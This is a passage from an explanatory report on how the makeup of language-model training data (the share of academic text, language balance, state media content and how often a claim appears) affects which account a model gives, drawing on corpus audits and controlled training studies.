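| Web pages | 87.4% | 76.1% | 0.6 |
| Academic PDFs | 10.4% | 13.6% | 0.8 |
| Code | 1.5% | 6.9% | 3.0 |
| Mathematical web pages | 0.4% | 2.6% | 4.5 |
| arXiv papers | 0.2% | 0.9% | 2.4 |
| Wikipedia and Wikibooks | 0.04% | 0.04% | 0.7 |

The crawler that collected the "academic PDFs" started from academic sites and paper repositories, but it collected other documents too. *olmOCR* (2025), which describes the software that extracts the text, reports that only 60% of the PDFs were academic in a sample from a crawl of about the same size. If that proportion held after cleaning, which is uncertain, academic documents would make up about 8% of the mix, plus the 0.9% from arXiv.

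The team set the shares using a method similar to the search for an MMLU mixture. They trained many very small models on different mixtures, estimated how the mixture affected results on a set of benchmarks, and looked for the best mixture. They avoided repeating any source more than about four to seven times, because further repetition brings rapidly diminishing returns. This did not limit the share of PDFs, since seven passes over them would have produced more text than the entire mix. The weight of academic text therefore reflects what improved benchmark results, which have the same drawbacks as exam scores.

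The averages also don't show how often individual web pages were repeated. The team sorted the pages by topic, then ranked those on each topic with a quality classifier similar to DCLM's. In one example, they discarded the bottom 40% and repeated the top 5% seven times. After deduplication, the number of times a model is trained on a page depends on the page's topic and classifier score, not on how many sites had copied it. A clear popular explanation could qualify for those repeats as easily as a specialist's.

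Before post-training, the developers trained the model on a further 100 billion tokens of selected text. Academic PDFs made up 5.0% of this, slightly less than a set of multiple-choice questions based on Reddit (5.9%). The developers made the questions by having GPT-4o mini, an OpenAI model, rewrite posts and replies from forums on academic subjects. In a trial, adding the questions raised the MMLU score by 3 points. Unless GPT-4o mini corrected the replies, some of the answers marked as correct presumably rest on what forum users believed.

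### What crawlers can reach

The Olmo 3 crawler did not bypass paywalls, and it followed robots.txt, the file in which site owners list pages that crawlers should not visit. It still found 238 million PDFs, of which about 100 million remained after cleaning. So a developer can gather a lot of specialist text without paying for it, but the collection will be skewed towards preprints, theses, open-access papers and manuscripts their authors have posted.

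For most of the biomedical literature, the Pile could include only abstracts, which seldom have room for all of a study's limitations. When Gao and colleagues built the dataset, PubMed offered abstracts of 30 million publications, while PubMed Central had the full text of nearly five million. Most of the full texts were recent, because the US National Institutes of Health has since 2008 required free access to the research it funds.

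Access also varies between fields. The arXiv papers are mostly in mathematics, computer science and physics. The Pile had no separate collection of education research, where much of the dispute over learning styles takes place. So a corpus can have a large academic share but contain little from the specialists on a given question.

The amount of text that paywalls keep out of a corpus is hard to measure from the corpus itself. Incomplete pages, including those cut short by a paywall or a login screen, made up 0.9% of the corpus that Wettig and colleagues sorted. But a crawler can't record the length of a paper it never received, and cleaning rules discard many short pages. The same problem arises when site owners block crawlers altogether.

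Some developers have used text from outside the open web. Books3, which supplied 12.1% of the Pile, was a copy of books from a private file-sharing site. A company that licenses a publisher's archive could train on papers that no open crawler can reach, and end up with a very different mix of training text.

Developers of the leading closed models do not publish their training mixes. Parmar and colleagues noted in 2024 that most leading developers, including OpenAI and Anthropic, did not disclose how they turned raw text into training sets. Ettinger and colleagues make a similar complaint about the open-weight models that much reinforcement learning research builds on, whose developers release the finished model but not its training text. The open mixes are a poor guide to the undisclosed ones, because their main academic sources make up anywhere from 1.5% to 27% of the text.

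### The ratio that matters is the one for each question

Whose view a model gives on a particular question depends on the balance of text about that question, which can be very different from the balance in the whole corpus. Famous topics attract bloggers, journalists and quiz writers, while an obscure topic may have only specialist text. Even a complete list of the model's sources would therefore not show whose view it gives on a particular question.

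Suppose a corpus contains 10,000 passages about left-brained and right-brained people, 50 of them academic. It also contains 40 passages on how the brain's language and attention networks lean to opposite sides, 36 of them academic. Academic writing makes up 0.5% of the passages on the first topic and 90% on the second. If developers double the weight of all academic writing, the shares rise to about 1% and 95%. The model's default answer probably stays the same on both topics.

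Each academic passage on the left-brain question would have to count 199 times for the academic passages to match the popular ones, far more than the seven passes that Ettinger and colleagues allowed. Extra weight makes the most difference to questions between these extremes. If a third of the passages are academic, doubling their weight gives them the same total weight as the rest.

The published audits are too coarse to show where a question falls in this range. A scheme with 24 topics may put a left-brain quiz, a lesson plan and a brain-imaging study in three different categories, each of which also contains text on many other questions. To find out, someone would have to search the corpus for passages about that question.

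Auditors would also have to read what the popular passages claim, because popular writers often agree with the specialists. If 8,000 of the 9,950 popular passages about left-brained people debunked the idea, a model that copied the majority would give the specialists' answer even though its corpus contained hardly any specialist text.

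## Comparisons across languages: what the dominance of English does

The balance between specialist and popular text on a question also depends on which languages the corpus includes. Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, sampled Common Crawl pages with at least 500 characters of text and sorted them by the crawl's language labels. In August 2026 an estimated 35.9% of these pages were in English only, 25.0% contained English and at least one other language, and 37.3% contained no English. The shares have changed little since January 2019, when 39.0% of pages were in English only. W3Techs' *Historical trends in the usage statistics of content languages for websites* (2026) counts sites rather than pages and gives English a larger share, 49.5% in August 2026, with Spanish next at 6.0%.

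English accounts for a larger share of the web than of the world's speakers, and a still larger share of scientific papers. By the usual estimates, fewer than one person in five speaks English, even counting those who learned it as a second language. The large majority of papers in the main international indexes are in English, though these indexes probably overstate its share of science because they cover English-language journals more fully than others. Common Crawl likewise acknowledges that its web data has always been biased towards English.

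Developers often increase English's share further. The web pages that make up 76% of Olmo 3's training mix are all in English. The Common Crawl portion of TxT360, another open training set, is also entirely English, as its developers confirmed in *about language distribution*, a discussion started by Leon-Leee. Other developers collect text in more languages. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (Li, Haider and colleagues, 2026) describes a widely used pair of open corpora: FineWeb, with over 15 trillion tokens of English, and FineWeb-2, with over 3 trillion words in 1,868 combinations of language and script. A word often takes more than one token, so English outweighs everything else by less than five to one, but the smaller corpus is divided among all the other languages.

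### International and local expertise

The dominance of English can help or harm the expert view, depending on which language specialists publish in. A Hungarian neuroscientist who studies the two halves of the brain will usually publish in English and write in Hungarian mainly for students and the public. A developer who drops all Hungarian text therefore loses little of the specialist literature on that question. The popular Hungarian text may be of little value too, given how many Hungarian trainee teachers believed the myth.

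On other questions, specialists write mostly in the local language. Examples are a country's inheritance law, the history of one region, the treatments a national health service recommends, and the best time to sow a crop on a particular soil. English text about these subjects comes largely from travel writers, expatriates and foreign journalists. Suppose a corpus has 1,000 English passages about Slovenian inheritance law, 20 of them by lawyers, and 300 Slovenian passages, 90 of them by lawyers. Lawyers wrote 8.5% of all the passages. If the developer keeps only the English ones, the lawyers' share falls to 2%.

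The language of the prompt is also a very strong clue to who is writing. In the mixture formula, a question in Slovenian makes Slovenian writers far more probable, so the lawyers' share could approach 30%, whereas a question in English makes those writers less probable, even if the developer kept all the Slovenian text. A foreigner who asks about Slovenian law in English may therefore get the expatriates' account, when the same model would have given a Slovenian user the lawyers' account.

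Real local-language text may contain far fewer specialists than this example assumes. In *The Growing Gains and Pains of Iterative Web Corpora Crawling*, Kuzman Pungeršek, Rupnik and colleagues (2026) describe a 2024 crawl of seven South Slavic national webs that yielded 17.0 billion words. They used a classifier to sort the texts by genre and found that news made up more than 70% of the Bosnian, Macedonian and Montenegrin texts and 30–40% of the Croatian and Slovenian ones. Sport was the most common news topic in most of the seven languages. Forums supplied another 10–13% of the Bulgarian, Serbian and Slovenian texts. So a model that follows the majority of local text will often follow local journalists.

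Some text in a local language is translated from another language. Kuzman Pungeršek and colleagues inspected the largest sites by hand and found that machine-generated and machine-translated sites supplied a much larger share of the text than in a crawl two to three years earlier. A translated page can repeat the popular English account in Slovenian and be counted as Slovenian text. The team removed such sites from its corpora, but developers who process hundreds of languages automatically can't easily do the same. FineWeb-2, for instance, has no separate Montenegrin section.

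In smaller languages a government can also supply much of the text. Li and colleagues searched FineWeb and FineWeb-2 for pages from state media, meaning outlets that a government owns, runs or heavily influences. These made up 17.8% of the Uyghur pages and 7.8% of the Belarusian ones, compared with 0.19% of English pages in 2025. In both Uyghur and Belarusian, nearly 60% of the state media pages came from outlets under editorial control. The share was also high in Norwegian Nynorsk (7.7%) and Māori (6.8%), but all of those pages came from broadcasters with editorial independence. How close local text is to independent expert opinion may therefore vary by language.

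### What one model recalled in twelve languages

*Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested how well knowledge passes between languages in OLMo-7B, an earlier model from the Allen Institute. Its training corpus, Dolma, is mostly English, with some text in other languages. The researchers asked the model for 1,197 facts, such as the capital of France or someone's place of birth, each in twelve languages. They then counted the documents in Dolma that contained both parts of the fact, such as "France" and "Paris", in the language of the question.

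Late in training, after about 1.7 trillion tokens, the correlation between the logarithm of this count and the probability of correct recall was 0.93, so each tenfold increase in frequency raised the recall rate by roughly the same amount. The correlation was already strong after about 125 billion tokens. English recall reached around 80% after 209 billion tokens and then hardly improved.

Liu and colleagues' counts, which exclude facts with identical names in two of the languages, show that the model recalled 82% of the facts in English, 60% in French, 26% in Chinese and 18% in Arabic. Most of the facts it couldn't give in Arabic were therefore facts it could give in English.

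The correlation of 0.93 describes an overall trend, and frequency predicts the recall of any single fact much less well. For each language, the team found the document count that best separated the facts the model recalled from those it didn't. In Arabic, the best cut-off was 3,485 documents, and only one of the 210 recalled facts reached it. The cut-off classified 83% of the Arabic facts correctly, but so would assuming that the model never recalls anything in Arabic. The correlation also pools all twelve languages, so it probably partly reflects the contrast between English, where facts are frequent and recall is good, and languages where neither is true. But the trend also appeared within individual languages. In Russian, the model recalled nearly every fact that occurred in more than 1,000 documents.

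Liu and colleagues attribute most of the other 209 Arabic successes, and similar ones in other languages, to transfer from English. As evidence, they compared the model's internal representation of each question with its representation of the English version. For rare facts, the two representations were more alike when the model recalled the fact than when it didn't.

Transfer was limited to certain kinds of fact, and was most common where the answer was one of a few names, such as a continent or a religion. Languages written in the Latin alphabet gained on more kinds of question, including people's citizenship, partly because names look alike across them ("Bulgaria" is "Bulgària" in Catalan). Ukrainian seems to have gained more from Russian, which shares its alphabet, than from English. The count of transferred facts may be too high, because a model that has learned the Arabic words for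 the continents will sometimes guess the right one.

None of the 1,197 facts is a disputed scientific claim. If mainly names transfer between languages, a specialist's argument against a popular belief might not. A model could then reject the left-brain story in English but repeat it in Arabic. Liu and colleagues did not test this, and their model is small and dated. They also cite a 2022 study by Yin and colleagues, which found that English was often the best language for asking models about everyday life in a given country, even China. So asking in the local language doesn't reliably bring out local knowledge, at least in older models.

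### The same question in two languages

Newer models do much better on medical questions with agreed answers. *MIRA* (Xu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) used 60 low-risk health questions in English and Chinese, on subjects such as vaccination and osteoporosis, and varied the wording to produce 4,320 prompts. It tested five models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and the Chinese models DeepSeek V4 Pro and Qwen3.6-Plus. Two medically trained reviewers checked a sample of 230 answers and found no factual errors. Language affected how much useful information the answers contained, but the effect differed between models, and there was no general disadvantage for Chinese. All five models gave less complete answers when the wording suggested that the user knew little about medicine.

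This is a favourable case, because Chinese has a great deal of text and the questions were not controversial. On political questions, the language of the prompt makes a clear difference. In *State media control influences large language models*, Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-3.5 about China's leaders and institutions in Chinese and English, and its answers were more favourable in Chinese. They found the same difference with the kind of questions real users ask.

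They then looked at 37 countries that are each home to at least 70% of the speakers of a language. Models described a government more favourably in the country's own language where the media were less free. This is only a correlation, and countries with less media freedom differ from others in many ways. The researchers got the same results for both the Chinese–English comparison and the 37 countries with the newest models available at publication.

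Models that take images as well as text show a similar difference. In the 21,708 trials reported in *How China-Origin Vision-Language Models Move from Refusal to Reframing in State Alignment* (2026), 15.98% of answers to Chinese prompts took the state's framing, compared with 5.85% of answers to English ones. The increase was about the same for each family of models, including after controlling for the models' origin, so post-training by Chinese companies probably doesn't explain all of it.

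### A missing claim or a different majority

A model may answer differently in two languages because it hasn't learned a claim in one of them, or because it has learned that most writers in that language claim something else. More text in that language or better transfer from English should help if the model hasn't learned the claim, but if it has learned a different majority view, more text of the same kind will only strengthen that view.

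The pattern of answers can help show which explanation applies. A model that lacks a claim should make scattered mistakes or fall back on what it learned in English. If it has learned a different majority view, its answers should consistently lean toward the local text, and that text should be plentiful. OLMo-7B's failures in Arabic seem to come from missing claims, since few documents mentioned the facts in Arabic and nobody disputes which city is the capital of France.

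On Chinese politics, the evidence points to a different body of local text, officially scripted or approved news. Waight and colleagues searched the Chinese part of CulturaX, an open training corpus, for long passages shared with newspaper articles that followed central government scripts or with articles from an app that distributes officially approved content. More than 3.1 million documents matched, or 1.64% of the Chinese text, about 41 times as many as came from Chinese Wikipedia. Among documents that mentioned political leaders and institutions, the share that matched ranged from 3.28% to 23.98%, depending on the keyword.

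These shares are well short of a majority, but they count only text that closely matches the two collections. Censorship also removes criticism from everything else that people in China can publish, so a favourable account can be the most common one even if the state scripted only a small part of the text. Filtering by source would remove little of the scripted text, since only 12% of the matching documents came from known government or news sites.

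To test whether such text changes a model's answers, the team continued training Llama 2 13B, an open model that had seen relatively little Chinese. They trained separate versions on scripted news, on other state-controlled news about the same topics and dates, and on random Chinese web pages. All the versions then got the same standard post-training in English, so differences in post-training can't explain the result. The version trained on only 6,400 scripted articles gave answers in Chinese that were more favourable to the government than the original model's almost 80% of the time. The other news and the random pages also made the answers more favourable, but less so.

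In one example, the team asked the models whether China is an autocracy. The original model and the version trained on random web pages both answered yes. The version trained on other state-controlled news described the system as a hybrid, and the one trained on scripted news answered no. A plausible explanation is that the original model was trained on little Chinese text and so reproduced the account common in English, which the new text then displaced. The experiment shows that a local account can have this effect on a small model, but it can't show how much of the difference in commercial models comes from training text, because their developers don't publish that text.

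Language is also only a rough guide to whose account a model has learned. Li and colleagues found 8.26 million pages from Russian state media in the English corpus, more than the 6.22 million in all the other languages combined. For China, the figures were 2.35 million and 419,000. Governments write in English for foreign readers, so an answer in English may draw on the same government's account as an answer in Russian or Chinese. Rival governments also publish in English. They found that Russian and Ukrainian state media took opposing positions on Crimea, so English text is not a neutral source for a model trained on both.

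### What a difference between languages leaves open

One question in Xu and colleagues' test is about the age limits for the nine-strain vaccine against HPV, the virus that causes most cervical cancer. They list the American College of Obstetricians and Gynecologists as the authority for the English version, and the corresponding branch of the Chinese Medical Association for the Chinese version. If a model gives a different upper age limit in each language, the difference alone doesn't show whether it followed the specialists. It may have followed them both times, because medical bodies in different countries can set different limits, or it may have taken the Chinese figure from an old news report or the English figure from a parenting forum.

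Suppose instead that the model gives the same limit in both languages. This could mean the specialists agree, or that the American limit, which appears far more often in the corpus, has replaced the Chinese one. A benchmark that rewards consistency would give the model a perfect score in both cases, but in the second, a woman in Shanghai would get advice meant for women in the United States.

To tell these cases apart, researchers have to compare each answer with what the relevant specialists in each country recommend. For vaccine limits, they can look up the official guidance. For a disputed border or a regional history, specialists in the two countries may disagree, sometimes because a government restricts what they can publish. The researchers then need to judge the evidence behind each position before they can say which answer, if either, reflects careful expert judgment.

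## Counts in open corpora: does the more frequent account win?

When developers publish a model's training text, researchers can count how often something appears in it and compare the counts with the model's answers. Liu and colleagues did this and found a correlation of 0.93 between frequency and recall in twelve languages. Most of these studies use facts that nobody disputes, so they show whether repetition helps a model learn an answer. Fewer have looked at which of two rival answers a model gives.

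### How researchers count

Writers can word a claim in many ways, so researchers usually count the documents that contain both names in a fact, as Liu and colleagues did. Even a simple search is slow in a large corpus without special software. In *Supposedly Equivalent Facts That Aren't?*, He, He and colleagues (2025) looked up 100 names in the 11-terabyte Dolma corpus, which took 20 hours with an ordinary text search and 20 minutes with a compressed index.

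Text searches also find the wrong things. "Buffalo" can be a city, a football team or an animal, and a page about the team may call it "the Bills" or just "they". Some researchers therefore use entity linking, in which a program works out which person, place or thing each name refers to. In *LMEnt*, Gottesman, Gilaie-Dotan and colleagues (2025) compared entity linking with text searches on English Wikipedia, using a language model to judge whether each passage mentioned the intended thing. Their method, which combines entity linking with Wikipedia's own links and the tracing of pronouns, stayed above 97% correct as they retrieved more passages. Accuracy fell to 84% for a search for exact names, and to 27% for one that also accepted nicknames and ignored capital letters, so adding nicknames to find more mentions may mostly add false matches.

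### More text, better recall

Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022) reported the best-known result of this kind in *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*. They used entity linking to count the documents relevant to each of thousands of trivia questions. BLOOM, an open model with 176 billion parameters, answered about 25% of questions correctly when its training text contained around ten relevant documents, and more than 55% when it contained around 10,000.

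People who could read the relevant Wikipedia text did best on the questions with the fewest documents, which suggests that questions about rare facts are not simply harder. Kandpal and colleagues also trained a smaller model twice, the second time without the documents relevant to a sample of the questions. Accuracy on those questions fell most where many documents had been removed. The second model had 30% less training overall, which made it slightly worse in general, but the experiment still suggests that the documents helped the model recall the answers.

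Each additional document matters less than the one before. Christoph, Ploner and colleagues (2025), in *From Data to Knowledge*, trained eight small models on Wikipedia and counted the sentences that contained both names in a fact. They then fitted a curve for the probability of choosing the right answer from a list:

P(correct) = 1 − 0.88 / (1 + *x*)^α

Here *x* is the number of sentences and α measures how efficiently a model learns. For the best model, α was 0.12, which gives a probability of 34% at 10 sentences, 49% at 100 and 62% at 1,000. The curve underestimates accuracy on the most common facts, since this model was right on 85% of facts with at least 1,024 sentences. But it suggests that a claim with a tenth of another claim's text is only moderately less likely to be learned. A model may therefore have learned a specialist account that is heavily outnumbered, even if it doesn't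 give that account by default.

A model can forget a fact even if it appears often in the training data. Gottesman and colleagues tested a one-billion-parameter model every 20,000 training steps. It learned frequent facts more often than rare ones, but it also forgot them more often. In total across the intervals between tests, it forgot 5.2% of the facts whose two names appeared together in more than 1,000 passages, and it learned 8% of those whose names appeared together in only 1 to 10. A fact counted as forgotten when a right answer became wrong, which doesn't mean the model adopted a rival account.

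The wording of the passages may explain part of this. Among very frequent facts, the ones the model got right appeared in more passages that gave both names in full, rather than using a pronoun or a phrase such as "the 47th president". This is only a correlation, but it suggests that a model may learn less from indirect references than from the same number of plain statements.

Frequency also affects how easily a false statement in the prompt changes a model's answer. Gottesman and colleagues put a false statement, such as "The capital of France is Rome", before a question about the same fact. The model was most likely to repeat the false answer when the subject and the true answer had seldom appeared together in the training data.

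The wording of the question matters too. OLMo 2 accepted that Diego Maradona has a sibling named Raul Maradona but not that Raul has a sibling named Diego. A study by He and colleagues found the same pattern for siblings, spouses, twin towns and neighbouring places. The model recognised a fact more often when the sentence began with the more common name, and the difference disappeared when both names were common. Since the two sentences state the same fact, how often that fact appears in the corpus cannot explain why the model accepts one and rejects the other.

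### Popularity judgments

Mozafari, Piryani and Jatowt (2026), in *Pretraining Exposure Explains Popularity Judgments in Large Language Models*, measured exposure by counting how often names appeared in Olmo 3's full training text, about 7.4 trillion tokens. They chose 2,000 people, places, organisations, works of art and products, repeatedly asked two Olmo models which of two names was more popular, and used the answers to rank the names within each type. The 32-billion-parameter model's rankings had an average correlation of 0.795 with exposure, while Wikipedia page views had a correlation of 0.755 with exposure.

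Mozafari and colleagues conclude that the models' judgments follow exposure more closely than they follow popularity on Wikipedia. Supporting this conclusion requires the correlation between the judgments and the page views, which the paper does not report and the two published correlations only loosely constrain. If two rankings have correlations *a* and *b* with a third, their own correlation can lie between *ab* − √((1 − *a*²)(1 − *b*²)) and *ab* + √((1 − *a*²)(1 − *b*²)). With 0.795 and 0.755, the range is from about 0.20 to almost 1, so the judgments could follow page views even more closely than they follow exposure.

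The choice of names also raises the correlations, because it is easy to tell a very famous name from a very obscure one. For each type, the researchers took the 200 most frequent and the 200 least frequent names in a larger sample. The larger model's correlation with exposure was 0.509 among the frequent names alone and 0.308 among the rare names alone.

Popularity is also an unusual subject, because how often people write about something is good evidence of how popular it is. A model that judged popularity by how often things appear in its corpus would be mostly right. The number of people who repeat a scientific claim is much weaker evidence that the claim is true.

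### Facts with two accounts

In *Blind Men and the Elephant*, Pan, Lu and colleagues (2026) studied facts on which sources disagree. They took a public web corpus and kept the pages that scored low on DCLM's quality filter, expecting the facts on them to be rare in training text. A language model then compared pages on related subjects and found pairs that gave incompatible answers to the same question. Another model wrote questions about 4,127 of these conflicts.

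The researchers kept a question only if an automated web search found independent, authoritative support for both answers and human reviewers approved it. This left 1,094 questions based on 402 conflicts. One is about Mother Teresa's date of birth, which sources give as 26 or 27 August 1910. Another is about how many people died in the 1918 influenza pandemic, where the two answers are 50 million and more than 100 million.

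Thirty-two models answered the questions without web access. Under the prompt, each model had to give every value it recalled if reputable sources disagreed, or a single value if it recalled only one. A response counts as complete recall if it gives all the verified answers and no wrong ones, and as partial recall if it gives at least one but not all of them and no wrong ones. Any other response counts as failed recall. GPT-5.6 Sol graded the responses, and human graders agreed with it on 90–93% of those they checked.

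| Model | Complete recall | Partial recall | Failed recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 52.4% | 45.3% | 2.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 50.4% | 47.4% | 2.2% |
| GPT-5.5 | 50.2% | 47.2% | 2.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 44.2% | 50.5% | 5.4% |
| Olmo 3.1 32B | 15.0% | 60.7% | 24.3% |
| Olmo 3 7B | 5.2% | 38.0% | 56.8% |

The strongest models nearly always gave at least one account, but they gave both only about half the time. For 18.8% of the questions, none of the 32 models ever gave a complete answer.

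To see whether the amount of text explained this, Pan and colleagues counted the web documents that supported each account, leaving out those they had used to write the question. They took logarithms of the counts, put them on a common scale and fitted an equation for each outcome:

outcome = α + β₁ × (exposure to the commoner account) + β₂ × (exposure to the rarer account)

The outcome is the share of models with complete, partial or failed recall on a question. Each β in the table is the change in that share, in percentage points, when exposure to one account rises by one standard deviation and exposure to the other stays the same.

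| One standard deviation more exposure to | Complete recall | Partial recall | Failed recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| The commoner account | −4.01 | +14.18 | −10.17 |
| The rarer account | +15.13 | −15.41 | +0.28 |

Models fail less often when the more common account has more text, but mostly because they then give one account. When the rarer account has more text, models more often give complete answers instead of partial ones. This suggests that a model can learn an outnumbered account alongside the more common one if the outnumbered account has enough text of its own.

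These figures don't show that the more frequent account wins, because a partial answer may contain either account. Pan and colleagues take the rise in partial recall to mean that models give only the more frequent account, and some of their examples fit this reading. When asked the price of the Freedom 251, a cheap smartphone, 24 of the 32 models gave partial answers, almost all with the widely reported figure of about $4 rather than $7. But the analysis doesn't include how often partial answers contain the more frequent account, which is needed to settle the matter.

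The prompt also asks for every account a model recalls, so the test is closer to measuring what models have learned than what they say by default. When Pan and colleagues compared temperatures of 0 and 1 on four models, complete recall changed by less than half a percentage point. Temperature probably made so little difference because the models could list both accounts, which left no choice between them for a low temperature to settle.

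A model can also learn an account and then leave it out of an answer. Qwen3.5-4B, a small open model, gave both reported dates for Marilyn Monroe's death when it answered directly. When it reasoned first, it gave only 5 August 1962 and added that no reputable source reported a different date. Reasoning had the opposite effect on some larger models. It raised GPT-5.6 Sol's complete recall by 14 percentage points.

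The document counts are only a proxy for the models' training text. Most of the 32 models' developers don't disclose that text, and the web sample consists of pages that a quality filter rejected, so it leaves out much of what developers are most likely to keep and repeat. Kandpal and colleagues ranked trivia questions by number of relevant documents in five corpora and found similar rankings, with correlations of 0.87 to 0.97. One corpus can therefore reasonably stand in for another when measuring how well a subject is covered, but the balance between two rival accounts could still differ from one corpus to another. The Olmo 3 models' training text is public, so someone could repeat the analysis for them with counts from that text.

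A high count for the rarer account may also mean that writers often discuss the disagreement. A page that gives a range of 50 million to 100 million influenza deaths supports both accounts and trains a model to give them together. Thirty of the 32 models gave both figures. Complete recall averaged 38.9% across all the models where the accounts used different methods to measure or estimate a quantity, but 18.0% where sources reported different things. Pages that explain a disagreement may therefore help a model recall the rarer account more than the same number of pages that only assert it.

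Few of these conflicts are between specialists and the public. One concerns the vote count on a New Zealand marriage bill, which was corrected after early reports. A model that gave only the corrected count would score only partial recall, although a careful expert might well give that answer. The equation also treats all supporting documents alike, so it can't show whether models give extra weight to reliable sources.

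### Where frequency and reality differ

All these correlations are hard to interpret because frequent claims are often true. If a model gives the more common answer and that answer is right, the model may have copied the majority, relied on a good source or favoured the answer that best fits everything else it has learned. To tell these explanations apart, researchers need cases where the more common answer is wrong.

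Chen, Gallifant and colleagues (2024), in *Cross-Care*, looked for such cases in medicine. They counted how often words for 89 diseases appeared near words for ethnic groups and genders in the Pile, and ranked the groups for each disease. They then made a second ranking from how strongly each of several models trained only on the Pile favoured sentences of the form "patients with this disease are usually from this group in America". For 15 of the diseases, they took a third ranking from official US health surveys.

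The models' rankings were in line with the counts in the Pile, whatever the model's size or design, but differed substantially from the real rates of disease. This is better evidence that frequency shapes a model's answers than a correlation on trivia questions, because here following the corpus made the models wrong. A lack of specialist text probably doesn't fully explain the errors, since biomedical papers and abstracts make up over a sixth of the Pile. Papers mention ethnic groups for many reasons besides reporting how common a disease is, such as describing who took part in a trial.

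*Seeds of Stereotypes* (Hansen, Andersen and colleagues, 2024), an earlier study by some of the same researchers, had more mixed results. It counted mentions of 18 diseases in RedPajama, an open corpus of 1.2 trillion tokens, and compared them with the patients GPT-4 described when asked to invent cases. Black patients were slightly overrepresented in the text on hypertension and far more so in GPT-4's cases. For tuberculosis, Hispanic patients were underrepresented in the text but overrepresented in the cases. GPT-4's training text is not public and the model had been through post-training, so the mismatch doesn't contradict Chen and colleagues, who used models trained on the same text they counted.

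### Mention is not assertion

Most of these counts record how often two words appear close together, regardless of what the writer said about them. Kandpal and colleagues checked 300 of their "relevant" documents by hand, each for a different question. Only 33% contained enough information to answer the question, and another 27% contained related information. Such errors can average out over thousands of trivia questions, but they matter more when a researcher wants to know which side a writer took.

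Counts of mentions can be misleading in medical text. In Hansen and colleagues' count, 45.7% of the mentions of race near a disease were of Black people, who make up about 12% of the US population. Some of these mentions probably referred to the colour black. Writers also tend to treat white patients as the default and to state a patient's race only when it is different, so the count reflects what writers thought worth mentioning rather than who gets the disease. Chen and colleagues had a similar problem with colour words in phrases such as "white blood cells". They tried software that could tell the meanings apart but gave it up because it was too slow for so much text.

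Debunking causes a larger error on disputed questions, because a page that rejects a myth has to mention it. Suppose two corpora each contain 1,000 pages that mention left-brained people. In the first, 600 pages endorse the idea, 250 reject it and 150 do neither. In the second, 200 endorse it, 650 reject it and 150 do neither. A count of mentions gives 1,000 for both, but 71% of the pages that take a side endorse the idea in the first corpus, compared with 24% in the second.

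Counting sentences that state the myth would not solve this, because a debunking article often begins by stating the popular belief plainly and rejects it a paragraph later. A program that processes one sentence at a time would count the opening as an endorsement, but a language model can learn from the whole article that a rejection tends to follow.

Pan and colleagues avoided much of this problem by using a language model to classify the accounts in whole documents as agreeing or conflicting. The same method could sort pages about a scientific dispute into those that endorse a claim, reject it or only mention it. If each page were also labelled as specialist or popular, researchers could test whether a specialist's endorsement predicts a model's answer better than a blogger's does. Specialist pages might still differ from blogs in length, clarity or number of copies, which is why some researchers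 set the frequency and source of a claim themselves.

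## Controlled training experiments: repetition, trusted sources and coherent errors

In controlled experiments, researchers write part of the training text themselves. They invent people or products that are absent from existing training data, decide how often each claim appears and which source it seems to come from, and then question the trained model. Some train a small model from scratch, while others fine-tune an existing one by training it further on a small set of texts.

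### Whether a model learns rare material at all

A model can give the specialists' account by default only if it has learned that account. In *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025) tested when a model learns from a small body of factual text mixed into ordinary web pages. They wrote short biographies, in varied wording, of invented people, each with a random birth date, birth city, university, degree subject and employer. They trained Pythia models of 14 million to 6.9 billion parameters on the mix. They then gave each model the start of a sentence, such as "Gracie Tessa Howell's birthplace is", and checked whether the model completed it correctly.

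Accuracy jumped rather than rising smoothly as the share of biographies in the training text increased. A model with 70 million parameters, trained on 320,000 biographies, scored close to zero when they made up between 10% and 25% of the text, and improved steadily only above 30%. A model with 410 million parameters and 1.28 million biographies scored close to zero at shares up to 30%, but its accuracy was about 80% when the share was 40%. When the researchers fixed the share and enlarged the model, they found a similar jump at a critical size.

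Longer training barely helped below the threshold. At a share of 20%, the smaller model went through each biography about 3,000 times and still recalled almost none of them.

Gu and colleagues explain the jump by the model's limited capacity. Training uses that capacity wherever it reduces the loss most. Storing a fact reduces the loss in proportion to how often the fact comes up. Using the same capacity to predict web text also reduces the loss, though by less and less as models grow. A fact is therefore worth storing only above a certain frequency, and because all the biographies appeared equally often, they crossed this threshold together. The theory predicts that

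threshold frequency ∝ 1 / *M*^(α + 1)

where *M* is the size of the model and α measures how quickly the loss on web text falls as models grow.

To check this, they gave groups of biographies different frequencies and found the frequency below which each model's accuracy dropped under 80%. The exponent relating this threshold to model size was 1.152, fairly close to the predicted 1.283. At that rate, a model ten times as large can learn facts that are roughly 14 times as rare. The pattern also held roughly in the Llama 2, Qwen 2.5 and Gemma 2 families, where larger models could generally recall less popular facts, with Wikipedia page views used as a proxy for frequency.

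The threshold applies to a fact's frequency in the whole corpus, regardless of who wrote the passages. Accurate journalism can therefore help a model learn a specialist finding that appears in too few papers for the model to learn it from them alone. A small model may also learn only the popular account of a question when a larger model has learned both the popular and specialist accounts.

Gu and colleagues propose two ways to make each fact appear more often without giving the factual text a larger share of the training data. The first is to discard some of the factual text at random. The 410-million-parameter model learned almost nothing from the full set of 1.28 million biographies, even when they made up 30% of the training data, a share that already harmed its general performance. Accuracy rose to 23.5% when they kept a quarter of the biographies and to 39.8% when they kept 56%, but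 it fell back to almost zero when they kept 62.5%, because each biography was again too rare.

The second remedy is to add very short versions of the facts. The researchers supplemented a set of real Wikipedia biographies with lines that gave only a name, a birth date and an occupation. Once these lines amounted to 30% of the original set's length, the model learned 20 times as many facts. When the researchers instead discarded half the biographies, it learned four times as many. But careful expert judgment, unlike a birth date, often doesn't fit on one line. A one-line version of the research on brain hemispheres would probably leave out which functions rely more on one side and how much people differ.

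These results also cast doubt on the common practice of choosing a training mix by training many very small models on different mixtures and comparing them, as the Olmo 3 team did. Gu and colleagues warn that small models may give little or no indication of what a larger one would learn from a small source. If a test model is too small to learn rare facts from journal papers in any of the mixtures, adding papers will appear useless, even if the full-sized model would benefit from them.

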